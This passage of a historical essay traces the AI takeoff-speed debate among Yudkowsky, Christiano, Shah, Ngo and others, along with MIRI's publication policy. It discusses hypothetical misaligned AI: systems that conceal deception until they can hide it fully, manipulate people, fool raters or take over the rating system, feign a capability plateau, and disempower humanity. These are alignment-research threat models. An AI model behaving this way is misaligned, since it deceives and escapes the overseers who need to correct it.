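None of the four steps requires a sudden takeoff. The argument would still apply if AI improved smoothly until it made world-changing plans. Yudkowsky did give Ngo two estimates about timing, which Shah did not include. He expected at best three months to two years in which only a few developers had dangerous AGI, and probably less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if someone gave it more computing power.

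He also left out Yudkowsky's admission about the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky told Ngo that AI had gained a great deal of ability without improving itself, and that he may have missed this possibility because he was busy arguing with Hanson. He still thought he had been closer to the truth than Hanson, since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simple design but could do many things. But recursive self-improvement had been central to his case for a jump, so subscribers interested in takeoff would have wanted to know that he had partly revised that case.

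### The objections

Yudkowsky first asked people to stop calling anything his "main argument" unless he had called it that himself. He had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other points to someone else. The same day, he added a preface to the transcript with a similar request, because he thought a long, rambling dialogue might spread largely through summaries.

Yudkowsky had already had this trouble with Ngo, who wrote summaries as the conversations went along. In one summary, Yudkowsky changed "the core concept" to "a concept". He complained that Ngo kept treating whatever Yudkowsky happened to mention as "the Key Thing", and suggested that people do this partly because it makes an opponent look obsessed with an odd idea. Ngo replied that he had stressed one thought experiment because Yudkowsky had described a similar one as a turning point in his thinking.

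Shah agreed to change the phrase but asked how much Yudkowsky's pessimism depended on the argument. It might be one of several independent reasons for expecting doom, or refuting it might change his whole outlook. Yudkowsky didn't answer in the published emails.

His second objection was to the claim at the end of step 3 that catastrophe follows unless people constrain the AI's goals. He wrote that this was "not my ontology", meaning he didn't divide the problem up that way. He also thought the wording ruled out too many possible solutions, and proposed saying that people should expect a catastrophe "by default". He had insisted on the same words with Ngo, because surviving might require hard things that nobody does by default.

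The third objection concerned Ngo's suggestion that fairly narrow AI systems could help save the world by doing alignment research better than people. Shah had written that Yudkowsky found this plausible but unlikely, since narrow systems probably wouldn't become good enough. Yudkowsky said it was "just not plausible". He argued that an AI able to do such powerful work would be dangerous because of the work itself, whatever method it used, and that asking for a safely weak system to save the world was like asking for water that isn't wet.

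Shah explained that he had taken the word "plausible" from the transcript, where Yudkowsky had used the phrase "the more plausible advance-specified miracles" when discussing an AI that designs tiny machines from a vast store of memorised patterns and never learns enough about the world to think about people. Yudkowsky considered alignment research more dangerous, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Shah had taken a small concession about designing tiny machines and applied it to alignment research. Nobody pointed this out in the emails, but the correction removed the mistake.

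Yudkowsky's last objection was about AI systems that write plans without carrying them out. The draft said he thought this "might be an improvement, but not a big one", and that the plan could be dangerous even if no "agent" wanted the goal behind it. He replied that such systems were no significant improvement if people used the plans to save the world. If the plans were too weak for that, the AI was safe but useless, or "strategically isomorphic to a rock". He found the remark about an agent confused and said he would never put his view that way.

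Ngo also corrected the draft's summary of his own views. By "narrow AI" he had meant any system without enough intelligence and agency to destroy the world, which could include a general AI that only answers questions. The draft also presented him as suggesting that narrow AI couldn't destroy the world because people would refuse to carry out destructive plans. He didn't believe this, and thought plenty of people would be willing.

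### From the draft to issue #171

Shah adopted nearly all of these corrections:

| Draft, November 2021 | Issue #171, January 2022 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "main argument" | "His argument in this dialogue" |
| Catastrophe unless people constrain the goals | Catastrophe "by default" |
| AI that does better alignment research is plausible but unlikely | AI that helps enough to matter is "almost certainly already dangerous" |
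| Only stating plans is a small improvement | Removed |
| Danger even without an "agent" that wants the goal | Removed |
| Ngo proposes "narrow AI" | Ngo proposes AI without "world-destroying intelligence and agency" |
| People won't carry out plans that destroy the world | Removed |
| Plans could serve ends that are not about real-world outcomes | Plans could have properties that "aren't just about outcomes in the world" |

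The corrected text was more accurate, but it kept an earlier sentence, in step 3, which said that selection "does not constrain the goals". Shah had asked whether to change that too, and Yudkowsky didn't reply to this in the published emails. Issue #171 therefore still described the problem in terms Yudkowsky had said weren't his, though its conclusion no longer used them.

The new sentence about alignment research gave Yudkowsky's conclusion without his reason, so subscribers could easily have thought he believed any AI with superhuman ability in one field was dangerous. In the dialogue he had been willing to consider narrow AI for a narrow enough task. If proving one difficult theorem would somehow save the world, he said, a shallow system might do it by memorising patterns, and building that system would become the obvious thing to work on. He rejected narrow AI for alignment research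 because he knew of no task that was both narrow enough to be safe and powerful enough to save the world.

Removing the phrase about a small improvement also made Yudkowsky sound less flexible than he had been in September. Ngo had asked him about an AI that only works out plans for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky said it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but that feeding it the real situation would remove the difference. He saw no obvious gain in safety from having people read an AI's real plans before acting on them. The draft did not clearly separate these two cases, and the published version removed both the error and his concession about the first case.

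The misleading sentence "It is the plan itself that is risky" stayed in the summary because nobody objected to it. Shah had taken it to mean that any plan powerful enough to build tiny machines would be dangerous, whoever wrote it. On 7 November he asked whether this meant that even a more intelligent Yudkowsky couldn't write a plan to help an alien civilisation while accepting its corrections. Soares and Yudkowsky both answered that they could help the aliens but wouldn't want to.

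Shah then realised he had misunderstood. He now thought Yudkowsky meant that reading a plan first gives people no extra protection, because a superintelligence with bad goals would choose a plan that convinced them and still killed them. But in January Shah published the sentence unchanged. The rest of it mentioned a plan that people don't understand, made for a goal they didn't intend, but not a plan chosen to convince them.

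By then Shah could explain MIRI's position better than he had in the draft. Also on 7 November, Soares had suggested that Shah try to describe what MIRI thought was still unsolved in a way MIRI would accept. Shah wrote that the main difficulty was getting an AI to care about what people really want. He said that developers can't train directly on that target, and that an AI that did well in training might have learned a different goal that happened to match it during training. He listed several things that would make this harder, including neural networks that nobody can interpret, races between developers, and a "fast / discontinuous takeoff" that left little time to understand the situation.

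Soares called this account "Passable", though he noted that it left out that a first serious mistake tends to kill everyone. It treated takeoff as one difficulty among several, which is a more useful explanation of how the two disputes connect than anything in the published summary, but Shah didn't add it to the newsletter issue.

### Shah's opinion on gradual progress

Shah agreed strongly that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning, that such reasoning is frightening, and that people will build systems capable of it. But he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky for three reasons. He thought imperfect safeguards might keep AI safe until it was capable enough for a pivotal act. He also saw a reasonable chance that AI would aim at a good enough goal without much work on alignment. And he expected people to cooperate to some extent in avoiding the riskiest projects.

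He then turned to takeoff, saying he expected heuristics to become less shallow in a "gradual / smooth / continuous manner" until they produced the plans Yudkowsky feared. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from a collection of heuristics to real consequentialist planning.

Yudkowsky quoted this passage in his reply but didn't say whether it described him correctly. Some of what he said supports Shah's guess. In a scenario he sketched for Shah that day, an AI's planning and its ability to connect what it knew each passed "over a threshold". But he had also told Ngo that humans contain only fragments of consequentialism, and had described a cat hunting a mouse as a "baby consequentialist". He evidently thought this kind of reasoning came in degrees, even if he expected it to become dangerous quickly.

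The guess was the only direct statement about continuity in Shah's coverage of the dialogue, and it may have made takeoff seem more important to the disagreement than it was. On 13 November Shah told Yudkowsky that his relative optimism came much more from doubting that AGI must be so coherent that people couldn't correct it. A researcher could hold that doubt and still expect a jump. Continuity mattered more to some pessimists, such as Connor Leahy of the AI safety company Conjecture, who debated Shah in December 2022. Leahy expected discontinuities to be a core difficulty of alignment, according to *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023).

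Issue #171 covered takeoff more directly in its second entry, on a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Shah thought they had mostly talked past each other, so he listed the ideas behind each view and left out their attempts to answer one another. He gave five for a discontinuity:

- Something made of 20 parts may have little effect until the last part works.
- Smooth growth in an input can produce a sudden result. An AI that can hide only 95% of its deception will do nothing suspicious, and will act once it can hide all of it.
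- A new approach may have unimpressive prototypes but improve much faster as people scale it up.
- Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees may also hold for AI.
- Regulation may keep weaker AI from speeding up the economy, so growth appears only when an AI can ignore the rules.

He gave four ideas in support of continuous progress. The first was that measures many people work hard to improve tend to rise smoothly. The second was that forecasters can estimate future progress from past returns and current effort. The third was that more effort makes progress smoother, so computer chips should improve more steadily than machine translation, and translation more steadily than coding assistants. The fourth was Christiano's argument that worse versions usually come first.

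This was much fairer to people who expected a jump than issue #80 had been, since that issue gave none of MIRI's reasons for expecting one. Shah wrote that he believed all nine ideas to some degree and that they seemed compatible. That would have discouraged subscribers from treating the debate as a choice between two camps. But without the replies, they couldn't see where each side thought the other's reasoning failed.

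### Both sides ask for concrete stories

Yudkowsky answered Shah's draft opinion with a complaint about optimists in general. He said a hopeful plan looks much more obviously wrong once it is described in detail, "and that is why the descriptions stay so abstract". An optimist might, for example, propose an AI that "just helps humans". The optimist may imagine it providing the recipe for advanced nanotechnology when asked whether it is powerful, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked whether it is safe. The vague description hides that these are different systems.

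Shah didn't think this explained his own optimism, and said he had the same trouble with stories of doom. He could easily picture a misaligned superintelligence designing a pathogen. What he found vague was how people had built it and why it was misaligned enough to kill everyone. He then gave three examples of AI that might help with alignment:

- One would examine a neural network and give its parts names that people understand.
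- Another would rewrite the network as a readable computer program.
- A third would look for inputs that made the network behave badly, which developers could use for testing or further training.

Yudkowsky had thought of similar tools. He objected that they would give people better evidence that an AI was planning to kill them but no way to make it stop. Shah replied that training on the bad inputs does change the system. By the next day Shah thought they really disagreed about how hard alignment is, though Soares wasn't convinced that Shah had identified the problems that worried Yudkowsky. In January Shah still told subscribers that whether "non-scary AI" could do better alignment research seemed a major point of disagreement.

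Yudkowsky then gave Shah a concrete story of doom. He imagined a larger version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games without being told the rules. The larger version practises on video games, puzzles and robot tasks, and also learns to predict text. Eventually it works out that humans affect some of its problems, and it begins to manipulate people. The developers see this warning sign but have no real solution, while other companies get closer to building the same thing.

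Shah accepted most of this, at least for the sake of argument, but his main question was what bad goal the AI had and how training had produced it. Yudkowsky thought this would be very hard to guess in advance, just as it would have been hard to predict human desires from knowing that evolution selects for passing on genes. He offered to make up "weird false specifics", but Shah doubted they would change his mind.

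In a later follow-up, Yudkowsky gave a more general answer. If people train an AI with their own ratings, those ratings will contain human mistakes. An AI that learned exactly what produces high ratings would find that it could get them by fooling the raters or taking control of the rating system. This explains how good training could still give an AI a dangerous goal. It also answers part of Shah's complaint, because Yudkowsky doesn't assume from the start that the AI is misaligned.

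### The limits of checking with the source

The draft's mistakes didn't favour continuous takeoff. Two of them made Yudkowsky sound more hopeful about safe AI helpers than he was, and calling the argument his main one overstated his attachment to it. Both men could correct these errors before publication, which is good evidence that Shah wanted to represent them accurately. The case doesn't show how often his other summaries contained errors, especially when the authors read them less carefully.

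On 7 November Soares told Shah that his account of an old MIRI paper used "a different framing, and one I find quite foreign". Soares couldn't tell whether the difference mattered, and acknowledged that Shah might have meant the same thing. An unfamiliar framing is harder to correct than a false sentence, and an author who is unsure whether the difference matters might approve a summary without recognising it as their own argument.

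A summary can also miss what readers of the original find persuasive. Ngo said the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. Shah's summary mentioned coordination only briefly, because the dialogue it covered had hardly discussed it.

Yudkowsky could correct the summary, but Shah's opinion followed it, and the issue included no reply to that opinion. Shah had made clear that the opinion was his own, and he left it almost unchanged after their long argument. MIRI published Yudkowsky's answers on its blog on 2 March 2022, more than five weeks after issue #171.

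## MIRI's silence and its return to the Forum, 2018 to 2022

On 22 November 2018, less than four weeks after the Alignment Forum launched, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private. Staff would publish a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected publication to make AI safer. MIRI's researchers could post on the Forum without review, so their own choices may explain why so little of their argument for a sudden takeoff appeared there.

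### Why MIRI went quiet

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) said that MIRI's research aimed at "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared this to the history of electromagnetism, in which Faraday filled hundreds of pages of notes with intuitions that Maxwell later wrote down in three equations. Soares thought MIRI was still at Faraday's stage and saw little use in sharing its notes.

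He also worried that MIRI's ideas might help people build more powerful AI. Some might turn out like interval arithmetic, which controls rounding errors by calculating upper and lower bounds for each result but doesn't make computers faster, and MIRI could safely publish those. Others might turn out like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Researchers couldn't tell in advance which kind they had, and Soares said this made them flinch from having ideas at all. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the room.

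His third reason was that MIRI had stopped trying to persuade anyone. One of his headings read, "When we say we're doing AI alignment research, we really genuinely don't mean outreach". He thought most of the world's safety-motivated research was already outreach. He added in a footnote that he and his senior colleagues had never been good at explaining themselves, but that they had now stopped making it a priority to try.

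MIRI's giving up on persuading others probably mattered more to the takeoff dispute than its secrecy did. The secrecy policy didn't forbid an essay on why AI would advance suddenly, because such an essay need not reveal unpublished research. But people who had given up persuading others had little reason to write one. Soares listed the drawbacks he expected, including fewer recruits, less feedback and warier donors, but he did not mention that other alignment researchers might hear only the other side of an argument.

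Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would at least show the field what such a step led to. The announcement drew less notice on LessWrong, where Bensinger's link post, *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), got 53 karma and 12 comments. The policy was still in force in May 2019, when MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described it again.

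### What MIRI still published

MIRI still posted some of its work. MIRI's *November 2018 newsletter* (2018) lists new posts on decision theory, AI systems that only answer questions, and corrigibility, along with *Embedded Agency*. In its fundraising appeal that winter, MIRI also pointed to a set of mathematical exercises and two forthcoming papers, one on agents that build their own successors and the other on "inner alignment", the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it on. This work concerned alignment but contained no argument about takeoff.

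In 2018, Bensinger posted short remarks on takeoff by Soares and Yudkowsky, including Soares's objection to the word "discontinuity". Bensinger later said he didn't think Yudkowsky and Christiano had talked about takeoff speeds between Christiano's 2018 essay and their 2021 debate.

MIRI's authors could still expect an audience for what they did post. In early 2020 LessWrong users voted on the best posts of 2018, and *2018 Review* gives the results. *Embedded Agents* came first. Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a story about people trying to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus, came second, and Christiano's post on fast takeoff came fourth. Only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, and they were LessWrong users in general, not just Forum members. The organisers warned that a few votes could move a post about ten places, though they doubted this would change the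 very top.

When Yudkowsky finally commented on Christiano's essay in 2021, he gave his own reason for not writing rebuttals. He said people found such essays comforting and nodded along if he didn't answer them, but if he did, another appeared three months later: "There is an infinite well of them." He said he had already tried and failed to teach people to see through these arguments, and had no reason to think that another long series of posts would work. He more or less apologised for his tone, saying he was tired and had lost a lot of hope.

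Yudkowsky may also have been holding back part of his case. When he and Ngo talked again that autumn, Ngo asked how they should proceed, given that Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to explain directly his model of how humans differ from chimpanzees. Since 2008, that comparison had been one of his main arguments for a jump. If he would not explain the model even in a conversation arranged for publication, no admission rule or editor could have made it public.

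### The 2021 debate on takeoff

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations ended the silence. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky spent several hours commenting on *Takeoff speeds* section by section, then met Christiano on Discord.

Yudkowsky began by rejecting Christiano's description of his view. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff, world economic growth would leap from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay around 5% until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so the leap would never appear in economic statistics. He was willing to predict that output would not double over a four-year period before that happened.

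His main objection was that somebody can always find a smooth curve afterwards. The first nuclear pile to go critical, in Chicago, was almost critical only an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. Whatever happens with AI, people will be able to look back and pick out earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one, but a slightly worse version can come first without giving anyone any warning.

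Yudkowsky thought Christiano had conflated the technology, what it can do, and its effect on the world, which need not grow at the same rate. He asked for an example of an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10% as much as Amazon. No cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much of the technology would come early. His claim was that if some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first.

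He also had an argument about speed. AI would take over AI research at about the time its contribution matched people's, so the pace at that moment should be roughly the pace at which AI was already improving. Suppose people contribute 100 units of progress a year and AI's contribution doubles annually:

| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12.5 | 112.5 | |
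| 2 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 11% |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |

In this hypothetical case, progress speeds up every year without any sudden jump. Christiano expected the next doublings to take perhaps six months and then three. He could not see why AI would overtake people only once it was doubling every ten seconds.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could draw such a table. He asked what the vertical axis of a graph of "AI progress" would be, and when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, which Yudkowsky thought would be interesting but perhaps not relevant. Christiano conceded one route to a sudden takeoff, saying a jump would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or weren't able to, and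 then one day changed their minds.

The next day Yudkowsky added what he now took to be the main assumption behind the essay, that the path to AGI is not a "secret", the investor Peter Thiel's term for a fact that people could discover but hardly anyone has. Christiano's argument depends on this, because otherwise one project could spend $1 billion on the path before anybody else had spent $100 million. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had vaccine factories standing ready when Covid-19 arrived, though they would have been enormously valuable. He allowed that AGI might happen to lie at the end of a path investors already knew, but he wouldn't accept this as the default.

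Leaving aside the word "continuous", this part of the dispute is about how efficient the AI industry is. If many well-funded companies are already trying every promising approach, big gains will be hard to find and progress should be fairly smooth. If they aren't, one company can still surprise the rest with a big gain.

### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky had said that people persuaded by essays like Christiano's were "caught flat-footed" by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could claim this only if he could have used his own view to predict them, because "you've got to be able to say something in advance". Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view had done badly from 2015 to 2020. Yudkowsky agreed in part, but thought events had differed from Hanson's expectations even more than he had predicted. In his later talk with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for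 a view close to Christiano's.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried several bets. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, to start below $10 million a year and then double each year. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or taken a massive leap in two, so he could only offer to bet against this forecast, on "literally anything else". Christiano also thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in one year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky found that hard to imagine, but he could win that bet only if the world ended first.

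Christiano came to understand better why it was so difficult to find a bet. Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to stop anyone from suddenly making a fortune with AI, even if they could suddenly build one that ended the world. That ruled out most of the jumps they could have bet on. It also means that years of smooth growth in AI companies' income would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than they might seem.

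Christiano, Shah, Bensinger and others joined Ngo and Yudkowsky for a follow-up. Bensinger argued that what people find impressive has no bearing on physics, so the way to forecast the first atomic bomb was to study chain reactions rather than the first steam engine. Shah answered that the bomb depended on entirely new physics, and that he knew of nothing comparable for AI. When a reader estimated from AI Impacts' cases that about 24% of technologies had advanced in a sudden jump, Shah argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%.

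Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one disagreement they could test, which was how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. They bet credit as forecasters instead of money. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, if an AI reached the standard in time, and Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

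Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, according to the LessWrong thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. A version of Google DeepMind's Gemini also solved five, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers. A commenter under the original bet reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

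Christiano had written that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he had also said he would raise it less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, and OpenAI's model failed on problem 6, which was normally the hardest under his rules. He didn't think the bet was much evidence about continuity anyway. His argument was about crowded fields, and few people had worked on proving theorems by machine, so there was no trend to break. One commenter said they had lost track of what the two men originally disagreed about.

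The debate was only moderately popular. It ranked 49th of the 149 posts in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, while the first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, on how hard alignment is, ranked 10th.

### "AGI Ruin" and its reception

On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. It was the long statement of his position that readers had been missing. He explained at the start that he thought existing methods weren't enough even to keep a powerful AI from killing literally everyone, and that he wasn't asking for provable safety or an AI with perfect values. This answered the reader of issue #80 who had wondered whether MIRI demanded a formal proof.

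Christiano replied two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which opens with a list of agreements. He thought there was a good chance that AI would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, that there might be no clear warning beforehand, and that the world might respond badly even if everyone saw the danger. But he also thought that researchers could learn a great deal from weaker systems before the first attempt that really mattered, and that AI would gradually get better at improving itself.

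Between the two, Soares described the "sharp left turn". He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would start to work well far outside its training, but whatever had kept it aligned would not carry over. This prediction of a discontinuity in the AI's abilities doesn't depend on how fast the economy is growing.

LessWrong users gave these posts a great deal of attention. The rankings below come from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, which covers 168 finalists out of 5,330 posts published that year:

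| Post | Author | Karma | Place in the Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | Yudkowsky | 929 | 1 |
| *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* | Yudkowsky | 354 | 2 |
| *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* | Christiano | 898 | 3 |
| *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* | Yudkowsky | 310 | 6 |
| *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* | Soares | 313 | 14 |
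| *A central AI alignment problem* (the "sharp left turn") | Soares | 272 | 43 |

*AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply also had the two highest karma scores of the year. Voting for a post doesn't mean agreeing with it, and many people must have voted for both. As in the earlier vote, the voters included LessWrong users who weren't Forum members. Still, the results suggest that readers didn't ignore MIRI's case once its staff wrote it down. Before the 2021 debate, though, researchers had gone more than three years without a full reply from MIRI to Christiano's essay. The newsletter published its last issue in July 2022, so it could do little to pass the new posts on.

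### Kulveit on continuity

In *Continuity Assumptions*, published in June 2022, the researcher Jan Kulveit tried to explain why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. He compared a true step with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. He thought most disagreements about AI safety, not just those about takeoff, came from people's intuitions about which of these the world contains.

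Someone who expects steps tends to sort AI into weak systems, which can neither kill anyone nor help with alignment, and strong systems, which could help but will kill everyone first. Someone who expects slopes also sees systems in between, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Developers could test for deception throughout training, notice the first clumsy attempts, and stop. Kulveit counted 13 points in *AGI Ruin* that rested wholly or largely on a step. He did not think slopes made the world safe, since people might align each AI system and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

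Bensinger objected that Soares and Yudkowsky did expect some curves to look smooth in hindsight, but didn't expect those curves to be the ones that mattered most, or think that anyone could pick them out in 2022. Kulveit answered that he could say the reverse, since he expected some jumps on measures nobody cared about. He thought Bensinger had confirmed that the two sides differed about the measures that matter.

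Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, had a more damaging objection. He imagined someone inventing a new learning algorithm that takes an AI from nothing to the level of a preschool child in one day, and to superintelligence the next. That would be a slope by Kulveit's definition, but it would bring few of the benefits. Kulveit replied that developers with good oversight could still stop after the first day. Another commenter asked how they would know when to stop if the AI could pretend to have reached a plateau.

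Byrnes also denied that the 13 points depended on a sudden jump in ability. Several need only a threshold, which AI can cross even if its ability rises smoothly. An AI can kill everyone once it reaches some level of ability, and people can use an AI to prevent that once it reaches some level. Yudkowsky claims that the dangerous level comes first, which could be true however slowly ability rises. Similarly, if yesterday's AI couldn't have killed everyone and today's can, tests on yesterday's may miss the behaviour that matters, even though the two systems are nearly identical.

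In his best answer, Kulveit questioned the threshold. No single AI could kill everyone in 2022, and he thought people might keep it that way by strengthening the rest of the world as AI improved. Byrnes doubted this because defenders would have to be ready for engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, hacked weapons and much else, while obeying laws and not fully trusting their own AI. For instance, he didn't expect any military to give an AI full access to its nuclear computers so that the AI could defend them.

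Byrnes seems right that Kulveit's count of 13 was too high. But gradual progress would still give developers more chances to learn before reaching a dangerous threshold, so it could make several of Yudkowsky's problems easier without removing them.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Byrnes returned to the subject in *Foom & Doom*, a pair of posts defending the old picture of a "brain in a box in a basement". He expected AGI to come from a new approach, not from today's large language models, and thought it could go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. If so, a long record of smooth progress in language models would be weak evidence about what came next.

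Byrnes reported that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had called even the field's move from game-playing systems like MuZero to language models "continuous", because both used machine learning. Byrnes found this baffling, since he thought aligning one was wildly different from aligning the other. Greenblatt replied that this wasn't quite his view. He agreed that developers had not moved smoothly from one to the other, but said the change had caused no large break in measures such as benchmark scores. If a new approach took over, he expected people to build a worse version of it first, probably with language models as a component. He also thought many safety methods would carry over to the new approach.

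This is Christiano's 2018 argument applied to a change of method. Byrnes's reply to Kulveit, that the worse version might come only days earlier, still applies to it. One reader agreed with both men and suggested that they stop using the word "continuous". Greenblatt thought this was a good approach to such disputes. Others kept using Kulveit's terms. Commenters linked to his post in September 2025, under an article about why MIRI was so confident that alignment is hard, and again in April 2026.

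## Other causes of the shift and what has been measured

Researchers encountered arguments about takeoff in the same years as better language models, new jobs at AI companies and new courses. Any of these could have changed their minds. Nobody seems to have tracked people's views closely enough to separate the causes. The available measurements are mostly counts of publications, which show what researchers worked on but not what they expected.

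### A map of alignment research

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. (This is the map of the field that also used 420 of the newsletter's summaries. It has circulated as *Understanding AI alignment research* too.) They fed each title and abstract to a language model that turns scientific writing into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts on similar subjects. They then compressed the lists into positions on a map and had a standard algorithm sort the texts into groups of near neighbours. They settled on five groups because adding more brought little improvement. To name the groups, they skimmed the articles and looked at who had written the most:

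- Agent alignment covers AI systems that take actions, usually trained by reinforcement learning.
- Alignment foundations covers formal and conceptual groundwork, including MIRI's kind of research.
- Tool alignment covers systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- AI governance covers the political, economic and ethical side of the transition to advanced AI.
- Value alignment covers ways of learning what people want and keeping AI from acting against it.

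Takeoff did not form its own group on the map, so the map can't show whether essays on one side of the takeoff debate became more common. It does show that most work on foundations appeared on the Forum, which counts against the idea that the Forum displaced MIRI's kind of research.

The foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work but was largely disconnected from the work on agents and tools, and comparatively few people wrote most of the group's work. *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, the researchers' summary on the Forum, calls this research "insular". If this is right, sharing a site had not brought the paradigms into as much contact as the Forum's founders hoped. But the researchers admitted that formatting differences between forum posts and academic papers could affect their map, so some of the distance between the groups may come from where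 people published.

The field grew from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400. At first, the number of arXiv papers seemed to fall in the most recent years. The researchers suspected that they had missed new papers, partly because they had started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it over arXiv's AI section. Adding the papers it found turned the apparent fall into a rapid rise, and some of them filled gaps between foundations and agent alignment.

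The group sizes are a poor basis for exact percentages. They add up to 3,201, although the posts and papers total only 2,845.

### Counts that depend on what counts

That bibliography was the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* ("TAI" is transformative AI), which its compilers built mainly to help donors compare organisations. They aimed for nearly complete coverage of formal research from safety organisations between 2016 and 2020, about 360 items, and added about 570 others less systematically. For technical safety research they got these totals:

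| What they counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With web content such as blog posts | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Output fell by a third or rose by more than a quarter, depending on the rule used to measure it. The compilers couldn't explain the fall and warned against drawing strong conclusions. They also called their coverage of blog posts haphazard.

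The database has only two subject categories, "technical" and "meta". Forecasting and policy both count as meta. Agent foundations and work on robust machine learning both count as technical, so the database can't show whether prosaic work was displacing MIRI's research. MIRI's policy of not publishing would distort such a comparison anyway. Apart from blog posts, MIRI's only 2020 entries were papers that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier.

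Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, objected that the database favoured well-known organisations. It included a robustness paper that Dan Hendrycks wrote with co-authors at DeepMind, but left out another of his from the same year that had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. One of the compilers replied that safety organisations answered emails asking for their papers, while unaffiliated researchers were hard to track. The compiler admitted that papers explicitly presented as safety research were easier to recognise. This could make prosaic work look rarer than it was, since many machine-learning researchers don't describe their papers that way.

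No one has published a count of the newsletter's entries on agent foundations, machine-learning safety and forecasting. Shah's spreadsheet could be used to make one, but the count would reflect his choices as well as what people were writing, because he often left out good work on agent foundations.

### What each cause would predict

The possible causes should have affected different people at different times:

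| Possible cause | When views should start to move | Who should move most |
|---|---|---|
| The essays by Christiano and AI Impacts | February 2018 | People who read the essays, wherever they found them |
| The newsletter and the Forum | From April and July 2018 | Regular readers, especially those who read only summaries |
| Language models and scaling laws | 2019 and 2020 | Anyone following machine learning |
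| Hiring by AI companies | Gradually, as teams grew | Nobody in particular, since newcomers change the average |
| Introductory courses | About 2021 | People entering the field |

A survey of what researchers believed in, say, 2022 could measure the shift, but distinguishing these causes would also require asking researchers when they changed their minds and what they had read by then.

### Language models

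OpenAI's GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs in 2019, and a year later GPT-3 could pick up simple tasks from a few examples. Both were mostly larger versions of a known design. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the pattern behind this progress as "scaling laws". A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, fell smoothly as developers used more computing power (C), roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power therefore reduced the loss by about 11%.

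These results gave researchers a strong reason to do prosaic work, even if they had not read Christiano. If scaling up existing methods might produce very capable AI, it made sense to study the safety of those methods.

Smooth falls in loss were limited evidence about takeoff because they can produce sudden gains in abilities people care about. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model must get them all right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of finishing rises from about 0.1% to 35%. People could therefore cite the same progress as evidence of continuity or of a jump, depending on whether they looked at loss or success on the task.

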